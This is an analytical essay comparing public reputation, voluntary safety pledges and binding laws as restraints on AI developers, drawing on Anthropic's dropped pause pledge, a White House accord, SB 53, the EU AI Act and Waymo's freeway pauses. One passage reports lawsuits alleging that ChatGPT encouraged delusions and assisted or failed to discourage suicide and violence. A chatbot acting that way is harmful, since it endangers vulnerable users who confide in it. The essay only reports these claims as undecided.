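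Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely still thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's website lists three more revisions of the policy by the end of May.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

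### What the broken promise cost

Customers did not visibly punish Anthropic. Four days after the company dropped the pledge, Claude topped Apple's US App Store amid the backlash against OpenAI. That backlash overshadowed the dropped pledge, so the episode cannot show how users would have reacted to the broken promise alone.

Critics challenged Anthropic again on November 18, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its organizer, the Center for AI Safety, accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it had warned about, dropping its commitments to pause and lobbying to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

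The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, as well as people who want AI developed as fast as possible. Such a broad coalition attracts attention, but its members want different things. In the statement, they object to Anthropic's lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which people who want stricter rules and people who want none can both oppose.

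One of the signers' accusations, that Anthropic had "quietly weakened its safety pledges", was partly unfair because the company had announced the February change and defended it at length. Stelling and colleagues contrasted this openness with unexplained changes at other companies.

The safety index also shows why the statement may not have persuaded many customers to leave. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after his institute's index put Anthropic first. He could believe without contradiction that Anthropic was unsafe and that its rivals were worse. But a customer who left Anthropic for another company in the index would have moved to one with a lower grade.

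Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised in an initial public offering (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of the day (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

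Nine days later its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. No evidence connects this fall to the statement, and an event study could not show whether the statement caused it, because a newly listed company has no history of normal price movements for comparison. The statement may have put off some buyers, but it did not prevent the sale. Anthropic had also warned buyers in its prospectus, which mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

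*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how some prominent safety researchers who had counted as Anthropic's allies came to see it as a threat. More than 100 people, including former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. This opposition could hurt recruitment, since most of Anthropic's early staff came from the safety community. But the company now has more than 5,000 employees and probably depends less on that community.

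Critics singled out Anthropic partly because it advertises its caution, much as Greenpeace used BP's green image against BP. xAI received a failing grade in the safety index but faced no comparable statement. If companies conclude that making promises attracts more criticism than behaving badly, they will make fewer promises.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has tried voluntary promises too. On September 29, 2026, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

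The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company now has until December 31 to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that deadlines for standards on internal controls and for reviews by company boards follow in January. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

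The dates still make the promise easier to enforce through publicity than a promise to be "responsible". On January 1 any reporter can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would itself be news.

However, a company can hire an auditor and still fail the audit. The companies have to choose their auditors before the standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may start work without a common test. An audit can also be narrow. Anthropic's earlier policy provided for outside reviews about once a year, but these covered whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures had made its models safe. The accord would still be an advance for some signatories. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies they assessed, including OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia, no marks for internal audit.

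Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. That possibility gives the companies a reason to comply that has little to do with public opinion.

The same government had already limited two releases that year without a new law. At its request, OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" while officials assessed the model, and released it to the public on July 9. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) compares this with an earlier directive to Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their hacking abilities. Both are clear cases of state pressure restraining frontier models. A company that had seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic would have thought carefully before refusing.

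### What the new laws require

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest duties and the largest fines. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

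A fine at that rate did not stop the launch in the earlier example, so the power to withdraw a model is likely to deter large developers more than such a fine.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who disclose serious dangers. The law turns a company's promise into something close to a formal rule, since the state can seek up to $1 million each time the company breaks its own framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

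A million-dollar fine barely changes the deterrence condition. A company that expected to gain $3 billion from an early launch would have to commit 3,000 violations, and pay the maximum fine for each, to cancel the gain. SB 53 may also encourage vague promises, because a company that promises less has less to violate. Anthropic says it meets such requirements through documents that include a separate compliance framework, so the law may never have covered the promise the company dropped in February.

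New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

States can also sue under older laws. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, following Florida's suit in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet decided whether the claims are true.

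These suits make safety advertising riskier. If a court finds that a company misled people about how safe its product was, the company has to pay because of the claims that built its reputation. But the suits came after the alleged harm, and years may pass before anyone knows what the penalty is.

### Waymo's two pauses

Driverless cars provide a rare comparison between a formal rule and a company's own decision about the same danger. In November 2026, several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure in California, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reported.

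Driverless cars need California's permission to operate, so the state's regulators could act even though Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and no cars had collided. AI developers generally need no such permission to release a chatbot in the United States.

Waymo's pause protected more people than California's order, which had no force in other states. But Waymo can end its pause whenever it likes, except in California, where it needs the state's agreement. It had already paused and resumed freeway rides once that year.

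It is hard to say how voluntary the wider pause was. Waymo may have feared bad publicity, similar orders elsewhere or an accident caused by the same software. By November 30 it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

Caution can also create risk. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that advantage extends to freeways, some passengers who switched to human drivers became less safe. But Waymo had an interest in the result, and an average over all roads is weak evidence of how its cars handle a closed freeway.

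### The three restraints side by side

The table uses evidence from AI where it exists and from other industries where it does not.

| | Reputation | Voluntary promises | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Anything people notice and dislike, in any country, but often not harm to outsiders: polluters lost little beyond legal penalties | Only companies that sign: eight of 20 Seoul signatories had published no framework by late 2025 | Everyone within a law's scope, but no further: California's order did not bind Waymo in other states |
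| Timing | Fast, but usually after release: Meta withdrew its tagging feature after three days | Can work before release: Anthropic prepared safeguards against weapons misuse | Slow to pass but sometimes fast to apply: California stopped Waymo before anyone was hurt |
| Certainty | Low: Google gave up Project Maven but kept Project Nimbus | Low to moderate: companies averaged 53.3% in the study by Wang and colleagues | Higher where a regulator can stop an activity, lower where duties are vague: Stelling and colleagues could not say what violates SB 53 |
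| Size of penalty | Usually small, occasionally huge: 0.12% of share value for ordinary bad news, about 25% for fraud | Only the reputational cost: Anthropic raised $81.3 billion after dropping its pledge | From $1 million per violation in California to 3% of turnover or withdrawal of a model in the EU |
| Durability | Anger fades in months, and stigma can weaken under threat: some German banks changed course within a week | Until the company changes its mind: Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months | Until politicians change their minds: Japan's near-total ban on arms exports lasted 38 years, President Biden's AI order less than 15 months |
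| Exposure to lobbying | Companies can campaign to improve their image, as German arms makers did | Very high, because companies write most promises themselves: xAI changed "would" to "may" | High: New York cut the RAISE Act's largest fine from $30 million to $3 million before it took effect |

Law's clearest advantage is that it can block an activity outright, but few AI laws do this. In the United States, the new state laws mostly require companies to disclose information, so they still depend on somebody reacting to the disclosures.

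Voluntary promises have the weakest penalties of the three, but they can cover dangers that lawmakers do not yet understand. Anthropic had to work out its safeguards against biological misuse before any law described them.

### How laws weaken

A fair comparison of public anger and law has to be based on how each works in practice, because laws can lose force before they have stopped anyone.

Delay is one way binding rules can weaken. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then moved its start from February to June 2026. A company that sees such dates move has less reason to spend money on meeting the next deadline.

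Governments can also repeal rules. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that nobody revoked the voluntary commitments companies had made to the Biden White House, so those promises remained formally in place after the order was gone. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not repeal those laws, but it gave companies reason to hope that a court might strike them down.

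Lobbying can weaken a law before it takes effect. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amendments that cut those fines by 90%.

Finally, a rule may be too hard to enforce. To enforce SB 53, officials must be able to tell whether a company followed its own framework, but many of those frameworks leave the important decisions to the company's discretion. A regulator with too few experts could have much the same evidence as the public gets from news reports.

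Still, legislation usually takes longer to weaken than a promise. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between February and May 2026 without needing a legislature's approval. To postpone the AI Act's duties, the European Commission needed the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments, which gave opponents time to object. An order that one official can withdraw lacks this protection, as Biden's order and Japan's export rules both showed.

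### How outrage and law help each other

Public anger often leads to laws that then replace it as a constraint on companies. After several teenagers who had confided in chatbots killed themselves, parents spoke out and sued. In October 2025 California passed SB 243, which requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for responding when users talk about suicide. An outcry might have persuaded one company to adopt such a plan, but the law applies to every operator in the state, including those that get no press attention.

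Laws can in turn reveal facts that lead to further public outcry. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their safety frameworks, the kind of explanation Stelling and colleagues found missing at xAI and Google DeepMind. Companies have often left harms to society out of their financial filings, so outsiders may learn of some dangers only if the law specifically requires companies to report them.

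Voluntary promises can also lead to laws. GovAI credits the companies' safety frameworks with providing a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and parts of the EU's approach. Lawmakers could see that such frameworks were practical because companies had already written them. But a law built on existing promises may only require what the companies were willing to do anyway.

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

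In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for rules that would go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes that American law require leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

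The plan follows from the reasons Anthropic gave in February. If stopping alone would put a company too far behind its rivals, a rule that binds all of them removes much of that disadvantage. In the earlier example of two racing companies, both would have gained from a law that made them careful.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase describes rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators that a start-up cannot, and a mandatory wait could help whichever company is ahead when the rule takes effect. The signers of the November statement had also accused Anthropic of seeking self-serving regulation.

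But a company can benefit from a rule that also makes the public safer, so Anthropic's interest does not settle whether the plan is good. Some of the plan's proposals would also hurt Anthropic. A power to block training, for example, would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

How much the plan favored large companies would depend on which models it covered and who wrote the tests. If the rules applied only to the most powerful models, as SB 53's strictest duties apply only to large developers, most start-ups would avoid the expense. Sacks would have a much stronger case if Anthropic and its largest rivals wrote the tests than if independent experts did.
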